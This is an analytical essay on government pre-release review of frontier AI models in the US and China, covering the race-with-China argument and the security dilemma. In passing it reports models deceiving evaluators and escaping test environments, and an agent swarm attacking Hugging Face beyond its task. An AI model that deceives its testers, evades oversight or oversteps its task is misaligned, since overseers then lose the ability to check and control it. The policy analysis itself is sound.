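# Government Review of Frontier AI and the US–China Race: How Rival States Respond to Each Other's Oversight

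## What governments review before release, and what is in dispute

In a pre-release review, a government, or someone acting on its behalf, tests an AI model before the developer releases it. These reviews apply to frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The United States and China, whose companies compete to build these models, each had some form of review in 2026. American reviews are voluntary on paper and focus on dangerous capabilities, especially hacking. Chinese reviews are binding and apply when a company offers an AI service to the public.

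A review takes time, and it gives officials an early look at a model that may have military or intelligence uses. Each government therefore has reason to ask how much a review will slow its own companies and how the other government will respond. In Washington, the concern about delay is more familiar. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, attributed the administration's support for advanced AI to a prevailing belief that the United States must outpace China.

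### What testers look for

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert survey of the field, sorts the risks of frontier models into misuse by people, malfunctions of the systems, and effects on society. The Center for American Progress adopted the same classification in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Tests before release can address misuse and malfunctions, but effects on society, such as mass job losses, only show up once people use the model.

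Cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. It is difficult to regulate because attackers and defenders want the same skill. Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, put the issue on the political agenda. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that banks and hospitals can use Mythos to find and patch holes in their own systems, while an attacker could use it to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals. A high score on a test of cyber capability is therefore a reason both to give some people early access to a model and to keep it from others.

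For biological and chemical risks, testers check whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a weapon. The concern has some basis in how people have used AI models. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its operators set. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that Chinese official guidance now recognises three forms of it: models deceiving their evaluators, breaking out of test environments, and improving themselves. Deception makes testing harder because a model that can deceive its evaluators may also pass their tests.

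The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone found a way around it. Developers therefore often give the American testing body models with reduced or removed safeguards, as News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* describes. The testing takes place in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

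Open weights and distillation both change what a release gives away. An open-weight model is one whose trained numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, but largely loses that ability with an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. A review before release is therefore close to the last chance to act. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Because of it, a release can help rivals, who can query the model as customers do and train their own on the answers.

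### The American system

The first American step was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry. It required companies that trained very large models to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights, and the results of their own safety tests. The threshold was an amount of computation, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, regardless of what a model could do. The order did not require companies to let officials test anything or to wait for permission to release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts in its analysis of the 2026 order.

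Testing developed separately, through agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* dates the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these as covering pre-deployment evaluations and other research. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

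By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The assessments covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not listed, though CAISI may test for it under another heading. The five companies did not include Meta, which still had not joined in late June, when Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House was pressing it to do so.

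CAISI's standing is weak. No statute establishes it, and draft legislation to do so has not passed. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after his predecessor lost the post within four days, amid White House concern about the predecessor's ties to Anthropic. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Such arrangements make it harder for a foreign government to judge how far a CAISI finding reflects measurement and how far it reflects policy.

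The subject then moved from Commerce to the security agencies because of Mythos. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after calling off a first signing in May. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change from the May version was that the government's early access was cut from 90 days to 30. Section 3 of the order's official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the review, which runs as follows for a developer that takes part.

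1. The developer approaches the government while the model is still under development, to find out whether the order's provisions apply to it.
2. Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials whether the model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".
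3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The third step sets a period of up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, like much of the press coverage, instead gives the period as up to 30 days before the public release. The order limits the government's head start over the partners to 30 days, but it sets no interval between the two releases, so the wait for everyone else could be longer or shorter depending on what the developer does next.

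Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A model that gave unusual help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to learn about it.

Section 3(c) limits the scheme by stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers this the most important clause because it rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It also notes the irony that a benchmark able to show when a model crosses a dangerous threshold is what a mandatory regime would need.

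Critics of the design have focused on the NSA's role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. The federation would bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since there are currently no such criteria. Ropes & Gray pointed out that a non-American developer that submits a model hands it to an American intelligence service for classified evaluation, and that its home government may well object. The NSA's role looks no better to Beijing when the developer is American, because the agency testing models for their ability to break into computers has a professional interest in doing so itself.

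The order allowed 60 days for this framework, until 1 August, and a White House official confirmed that the administration met the deadline (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The tests assess offensive cyber capability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies and told them that the document would stay unpublished, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed among the unknowns which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

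It is harder to establish which companies joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft, according to an Axios report cited in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, and an official claimed that the administration was working with many more companies. But commenting on the draft does not show that a company submitted a model, and neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose who took part or what the reviews found. In late August the NSA's deputy director spoke of wanting access to all models but did not say which companies were participating, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The clear public case is OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we of course did it" when he confirmed that the company had put its model Astra through the voluntary review, according to NDTV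 Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

Altman's "of course" is understandable given what happened in June. On 12 June, ten days after the order and before any benchmark existed, the Commerce Department used its export powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model. As a result, both models were removed from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

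The left-leaning Center for American Progress concluded that the United States now has a de facto licensing system, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, agrees. Both make a good case about the pressure on companies, but the evidence is weaker on the review itself, because the Commerce Department acted under a different legal power and did not wait for a test result. The events of June showed that the government can stop a release quickly. Nobody outside the administration knows whether it would do so because a company declined a review, or because the 30 days ran out with a dispute unresolved. In the Brennan Center's reading, a developer could in principle go ahead over the government's objections but would risk legal and financial retaliation.

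In addition to the review, Trump signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI). The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary and leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire. Its first deadlines are at the end of December 2026 and January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

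### The Chinese system

China's binding rules are older than the American order and apply on a different basis. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply when a company provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's capability. The rules can therefore cover a modest chatbot but not a far more capable model that its developer has not released to the public.

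Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include most public chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Zhao told The Indian Express that the obligations do not all start at the same time. Certain assessments and filings may come before launch, and duties to govern content, protect users and label AI-generated material continue afterwards.

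China's rules cover training as well as finished products. Providers have duties over how they handle and annotate training data, and regulators can inspect both the data and the algorithms. But these duties apply to a company as a service provider, and inspecting training data is different from testing whether a model can be made to write an exploit.

Chinese laboratories also have no independent evaluator working inside them. Zhao contrasted this with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give an outside evaluator an employee's level of access during a model's training to check whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Chinese regulators can inspect, but the current rules give no outside body a continuing presence during development. China's AI Safety Governance Framework asks developers to validate safety during training, but only as guidance. Amodei's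 scheme is a proposal that American law does not require either, so the contrast is not between the two countries' current rules.

Open weights are a weak point in a system that regulates services. According to Zhao, a company that publishes weights for others to download may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Companies that later build services on those weights would individually come under the rules if they serve the mainland public. The rules would not apply to users abroad.

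### The two systems compared

| | CAISI agreements (US) | Executive Order 14409 (US) | Interim Measures (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Security agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | The provider assesses and files; regulators can inspect |
| When | Before release, sometimes also after | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before a public launch for some duties; others continue afterwards |
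| For what | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber capabilities | Content, user protection, training data and algorithms |
| Legal force | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary; section 3(c) disclaims licensing | Binding on providers of services to the mainland public |

"China regulates AI more strictly" and "America tests its models more seriously" can both be true. The Chinese state has more legal control over public launches, while American officials can examine a model's dangerous capabilities earlier and in more depth if the developer agrees. Anyone who claims that one country restrains its AI development and the other does not needs to specify whether they mean legal control over launches or access to dangerous capabilities.

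### How a rival can respond

If one of the two governments introduces a new review or tightens an existing one, the other can respond in five broad ways.

- It can speed up. It treats the delay as an opening, or fears what the reviewing state will do with early access, and it puts more money and chips into its own laboratories or relaxes its own checks.
- It can retaliate, by imposing a cost on the reviewing state or its companies. It might restrict their products, for instance, or publish hostile tests of their models.
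- It can copy the review. Officials may have come to believe in the danger, or may simply like the control that a review gives them. Davis Wright Tremaine traces CAISI itself to imitation, since the Biden administration modelled it on safety institutes in Britain and the European Union, though copying an ally is easier than copying a rival.
- It can cooperate. Zhao thinks that the most practical places to begin are notification of incidents, AI agents that nobody can control, and misuse by criminals and other non-state actors.
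- It can ignore the review and carry on with whatever it had planned for reasons of its own.

The responses can occur together. A government might copy a rival's tests at home, denounce them abroad and build data centres faster.

Outside observers also struggle to tell whether one government is responding to the other, because similar policies can have separate causes. China's filing rules came three years before the American cyber benchmark, so the existence of Chinese reviews is not evidence that China copied it. When both governments tighten their rules within a few months of each other, the second may be following the first, or both may be reacting to the same alarming model, and the order of events is not enough to show which.

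Reviews also usually come with other policies. Executive Order 14409 pairs its tests with a commitment to America's "global AI dominance" and to protecting its technology from adversaries. Amodei's essay likewise combines slower development with a block on chip sales to China and curbs on distillation. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive consequences of such a proposal along with its safety benefits, as any government probably would. If China retaliates against such a package, observers will still have to determine whether it was responding to the tests or the chip controls.

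The dispute is over which of the five responses occurs and why, and the reason matters at least as much for policy as the response. If a rival speeds up because a review has opened a gap, a shorter review would help. If it would have built as fast as it could anyway, shortening the review gives up some safety without changing what the rival does. If it is reacting to export controls in the same package, shortening the review would not remove the cause.

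## The view that safety rules give ground to China

Many American officials judge a safety rule first by what it does to their country's lead over China. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played two examples in June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" and said that Washington wanted to keep its lead, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". On this view, China gains ground while American companies wait for a review, even if Beijing ignores it, and gains more if Beijing responds by speeding up.

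The worry that regulation helps China is older than frontier models. *Regulate or Compete?*, an analysis of the China factor in American AI policy, finds it in earlier debates about privacy rules and breaking up the big technology companies. Those who now make the same kind of argument about AI believe far more is at stake.

### The argument's four premises

1. The American lead is short enough for a delay of weeks or months to matter.
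2. A review uses up part of that lead, in time or in the work of skilled people.
3. China will not accept an equal burden.
4. Coming second in AI would be dangerous for the United States and its allies, as well as expensive.

If all four hold, a safety rule reduces one danger by increasing another, and a government can reasonably refuse the exchange.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the best-known estimate of the US lead when he said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him to argue against him, but his figure shows why the length of a review became a political question. If each day of review shortened the lead by a day, a 90-day review would use up a third to a half of the lead Sacks describes, and a 30-day review would use up a ninth to a sixth.

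That is close to the worst case, because a developer can go on training its next model while officials test the last one. But the premise has a stronger form. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this as the main reason progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026. If progress feeds on itself, losing a month early sets a developer back more than losing a month late. A review before release would have that effect only if it kept the developer from using the new model in its own research, which a test of a finished model does not do. This is therefore a stronger argument against limits on training or internal use than against the reviews that exist.

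The skilled staff time that testing takes is harder to measure. Engineers who prepare a model for testers, or fix the problems they find, have less time for the next model, and a large company can spare them more easily than a small one. Sacks made a related complaint in September 2026. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he saw "regulatory capture" in Amodei's proposals, meaning that established companies would get rules that held back newer rivals.

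China already has binding rules for public AI services, so its companies do face some burden. The third premise must therefore be that Beijing would slow its frontier developers less than Washington slowed its own. Supporters can add that a Chinese promise to match the American slowdown would be hard to check. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei himself thinks a broad agreement to limit the rate of development would create an enormous incentive to cheat.

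The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Amodei agrees that such a lead would pose "grave danger". He argues that Chinese projects would run the risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

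Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds this part of the case "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Drones need minerals, factories and trained military units, and a better benchmark score supplies none of them. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. His objection is strong against the idea that a month's lead on a leaderboard decides anything, but weaker for particular capabilities. He grants that if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure with AI that American systems could not detect or counter, it would have a serious strategic advantage. Such an attack would depend on cyber capability, which is what the American review measures.

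### The order Trump would not sign

In May 2026 the argument changed at least the timing of a policy. Pressure for some form of vetting had grown since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, traces the pressure to banks and other institutions that feared for their own systems. By then, officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. An early, unsigned draft would have made vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

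The version that reached Trump's desk was voluntary. Developers would have given the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before public release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Agencies would have used the time to look for weaknesses that could affect banks, utilities and other critical sectors. The White House scheduled an Oval Office signing for Thursday 21 May.

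Trump called it off a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". He also worried that more oversight could become a "blocker" when AI was bringing investment and jobs.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allows the government at most 30 days of access, down from 90 in the earlier version. The signed text also lacks the 14-day minimum that the New York Times had reported, so a participating developer could in principle offer less than two weeks. The rest of the order changed little, so the length of the access period was probably among the "aspects" Trump disliked, although his 21 May remarks do not identify any provision.

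It is less clear who persuaded him. The administration wanted an order because of the banks' concern, and Trump gave his own reason for the delay, but neither shows whether a company or an adviser asked for the shorter window. The change from compulsory to voluntary review came earlier, and nothing Trump said on 21 May explains it. Critics of the signed order also had reasons unrelated to China. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

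The episode is good evidence that fear of losing the lead can shorten a review. It provides no evidence on whether a 90-day window would have reduced the United States' lead, since no developer ever worked under one. The administration also did not commit to leaving companies alone. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's newest models, which were off the market for a couple of weeks. Officials evidently gave the lead less weight when they feared that people could get around a particular model's safeguards.

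### Trump's statements since

Trump put the argument more bluntly after Amodei and several other heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he told reporters on a trip to Ireland that he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". In a live call with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, he dismissed fears of AI as "a hoax". Huang, though his company sells the chips that faster development requires, also considers the risks overblown.

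Sacks's reply was narrower. He wrote that he would support a company's decision to slow down if it found its unreleased models frightening, but told such a company to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This addresses a company worried about its own model, but not one that would slow down only if its competitors did too, which is the problem the call for coordination was meant to solve. In the press, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump.

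By November his tone had shifted somewhat. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, chaired by Xi Jinping, that "superintelligence", his preferred word for AI, was almost completely good but that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements". In the same speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran (2026), he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology.

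In the speech, Trump concedes a need for care but rejects international rules. Those positions are hard to reconcile with the claim that rules are harmful because China does not share them, since an international rule is the obvious way to place the same burden on both countries. A supporter can reply that China would sign and then cheat, but that objection applies only to rules nobody can check, and Trump rejects international rules of every kind.

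Trump's record on China also fits the argument poorly. He has kept controls on the most advanced chips, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 to China, and that his administration has held back from harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. It has also declined to sanction Chinese companies found to have systematically distilled American models. Its options are limited partly because Beijing could respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. This may be sensible policy, but the administration is already accepting some risk to America's lead for the sake of other aims. Someone who believes that every month of that lead matters would have to explain why safety should not be one of those aims.

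### The same argument against state laws

Officials and companies also cite competition with China when they oppose state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that burdensome state laws could benefit China and asked for federal relief from them. Senator Ted Cruz invoked the race with China when he promoted a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to strike the ban from a budget bill. Trump warned in November 2025 that China would catch up unless a single federal standard replaced a patchwork of fifty state regimes. The following month he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

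In this version of the argument, the burden comes mostly from the number of rules and the differences between them. A company may spend more time on legal work for many different reporting duties than on one demanding test. That complaint is fair, but it supports a single national rule, which could be strict. To argue for no rule at all, a supporter has to rely on the general argument and all four of its premises.

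A person can also fear China without opposing state laws. Amodei shares the fear, but his proposals for federal legislation would set minimum requirements. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state law.

### Amodei's version: slow down within the lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* accepts much of what Trump says about China but proposes a different policy. Amodei wrote it in September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training and technical progress would continue.

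His plan has three steps. First, evaluators would work inside each frontier company, a step Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. It could start with bans on particular dangerous uses and go on to shared testing for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He thinks any such agreement must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that a breach would not give one side a decisive military advantage.

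Until that last step succeeds, the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. Amodei argues that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. If the United States leads by *L* months and pacing sets it back *s* months relative to China, the remaining lead is *L* − *s*, and American companies stay in front as long as *s* is smaller than *L*. A review that delays American companies by a few weeks would use only a small part of a six-month lead. This form of the argument allows some safety rules, provided the delay they cause is shorter than the lead.

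This calculation also shows why Amodei wants a larger lead. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is right, a delay that long would more than use up the lead unless China slowed too. To keep democracies' lead "as large as possible", Amodei asks governments to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, prevent smuggling and the remote use of data centres, protect model weights from theft, and curb unauthorised distillation.

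The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. The two are compatible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows America. Timing is a bigger problem, because Amodei expects his measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years, but the swarm he fears could arrive within one. Curbs on distillation and theft might take effect sooner than chip controls, but much of the added lead would probably come after the first dangers he wants it to help address.

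Anthropic would gain commercially from a weaker Chinese industry, so its case for controls deserves close scrutiny but should not be rejected for that reason alone. The company has set out two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead because policymakers tightened controls on computing power and disrupted distillation. In the other, China competes close to the frontier because they did not. Anthropic presents the commanding lead as a way to avoid a "destabilizing" race between near equals, while Bauschard fears that Beijing could see the same lead as a sign that its time to act is running out.

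In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI systems, and pacing itself. Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he still wanted the United States to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Trump and Amodei are closer on China than their quarrel suggests. They disagree mainly about how dangerous American models are, and therefore about whether the United States should give up any of its lead to reduce that danger.

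### Qian's reply: how large a lead is enough?

Neither man says how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies AI development and regulation in China, made this her main criticism in December 2026. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would extend the United States' lead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. None of them had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough. She concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

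Her point can be put in the same terms as Amodei's limit. Let *m* be the lead that the United States insists on keeping after it has slowed down. Pacing is then acceptable as long as *L* − *s* is at least *m*. Amodei's warning about being overtaken implies that *m* is about zero, but his wish for a lead "as large as possible" sets no upper limit on *m*. If *m* grows whenever the lead grows, widening the lead never makes a rule acceptable, and "get ahead first" becomes a reason to postpone rules indefinitely.

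The criticism applies more to the people she met in Washington than to Amodei, whose company had already begun working with embedded evaluators regardless of the size of the lead. Trump's decision in June implies a partial answer, since he accepted up to 30 days of review after refusing to sign for 90. But no official has said how large a lead would make the longer review acceptable, so critics cannot know what evidence would change the policy.

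Qian believes the required margin keeps growing because people see Chinese strength in many areas besides the models. She examines six such perceptions, three about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three about its outputs (commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy).

On talent, people cite well-known researchers who have returned to China, such as Yang Zhilin, who heads the Chinese AI company Moonshot. Qian answers that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories also pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have less computing power for experiments. These figures are good evidence against a mass return from America but are less informative about people who never left China. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top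 AI researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing number stay there to work.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that Americans have more per person. The per-person comparison is irrelevant, because a data centre needs spare power at its own site. Her better argument is that electricity does not make up for a shortage of chips and memory. But that argument depends on China remaining short of chips, and so partly on the export controls that Amodei wants to keep.

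Laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western internet data, because Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with one another. This weakens the usual claim that surveillance and a closed internet give Chinese companies material that nobody else has. Raw data also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that later training, which relies on specialised tasks and examples, will take about 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. She considers the Chinese industry that supplies such data to be at a very early stage.

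The other three perceptions lead to a different worry. If China is already ahead in using AI, the frontier may be America's only advantage, and slowing down there would give it away. There is some evidence for this worry. Kumari cites figures from Fortune that Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, and that some Chinese models may be able to handle about three-quarters of one platform's engineering tasks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. Qian objects that many of these strengths are not critical to progress at the frontier. That is a good reason not to treat them as signs that China is about to overtake American models, but they may still matter more for national power than the frontier does, as Bauschard suspects.

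She traces the mistakes to a few habits, such as treating the Chinese government's stated ambitions as achievements or a few striking examples as typical. She thinks these habits stem from the lasting shock of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. She concludes that "but China" is more a psychological problem than one of capability. She may be right about the mood, but fearful people can still be correct about the length of the lead, which has to be measured.

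### Which premises evidence can settle

The length of the US lead is a factual question once people agree on what to measure. How much a review shortens that lead is largely factual too, although estimating it means asking what would have happened without the review. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate this effect and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. *Regulate or Compete?* had also judged the lead large enough to allow guardrails, even if they stifled some innovation. Both conclusions directly answer Sacks's argument, though better data could overturn them.

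How dangerous it is for a country to come second in AI is only partly a factual question. Analysts can study whether a lead of a few months in AI models gives a country better weapons, and how quickly its rival could find a defence. Measurement cannot settle how much risk a country should accept from its own models to stay ahead, and people who agreed on every figure could still disagree about that.

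Researchers can check whether China carries an equal burden today by examining its laws and how officials enforce them. The four-premise argument mostly assumes how China would respond if the United States adopted a stricter review, although this can only be predicted.

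## Two views of how a rival reacts: retaliation or adoption

Specialists disagree about how China reacts when the United States reviews AI models. Some think Beijing treats the review as a threat and retaliates, or at least prepares to defend itself against it. Others think Beijing adopts reviews of its own, because its officials face the same risks and have their own reasons to want control over AI. Adoption can include mirroring, in which a state adopts a control because its rival has one. But most people who hold this second view make the stronger claim that China would build its reviews even if the United States had none.

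### The security dilemma

Retaliation can happen even when neither government wants a fight. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but many of the things states do to protect themselves "decrease the security of others". Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade. Countries with colonies had to plan for what the ships could do, whatever Britain intended.

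No world government exists to enforce promises between states, and even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. A state's rival therefore arms as a precaution, and the state sees this as hostility and arms further. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains that it shows how states that seek only security can still end up in competition.

The strength of the dilemma depends partly on what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe. Americans now disagree in much the same way about how much of their AI lead they can safely give up.

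Jervis then asks whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the responses shrink until the process dies out. As a hypothetical example, if each response is half the size of the one before, a build-up of 100 leads to responses of 50, 25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200. If each response has to be one and a half times as large as the one before, the build-ups grow from 100 to 150 to 225 and keep growing without limit.

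Jervis also asks whether observers can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. Few weapons are that easy to classify, and the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agrees that many cases are unclear but thinks some are clear. A fortress, for example, cannot occupy foreign territory, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attack.

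The two conditions together give four possible situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell attack from defence | "Doubly dangerous": arms races are likely and a crisis can easily become a war | The dilemma remains, but both states can probably be safe enough |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma; aggression is still possible, but rivals get some warning | "Doubly stable" |

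### A cyber review as a security dilemma

Jervis wrote about fleets, forts and missiles. Applying his argument to the American review of AI models is an inference, which runs as follows.

1. The American review gives the government early access to the models that are best at hacking, and an intelligence agency, the NSA, decides which models those are.
2. A model that finds a flaw in an American hospital's software has also found it in any Chinese hospital that runs the same software. An intelligence agency that learns of the flaw can report it to the manufacturer, who can fix it for everyone, or keep it for its own operations.
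3. Beijing cannot see which of these the agency does, because the review is largely secret.
4. A promise from Washington would not settle the matter, because an agency that kept the flaws would make the same promise.
5. Chinese security officials therefore have reason to plan for the worse case. They might test models for the same ability, keep American models out of sensitive systems, or speed up work on Chinese ones.
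6. Washington cannot verify the purpose of those steps either, so it has a new reason to expand its own testing. The result could be an evaluation race, in which each government tests more because the other does.

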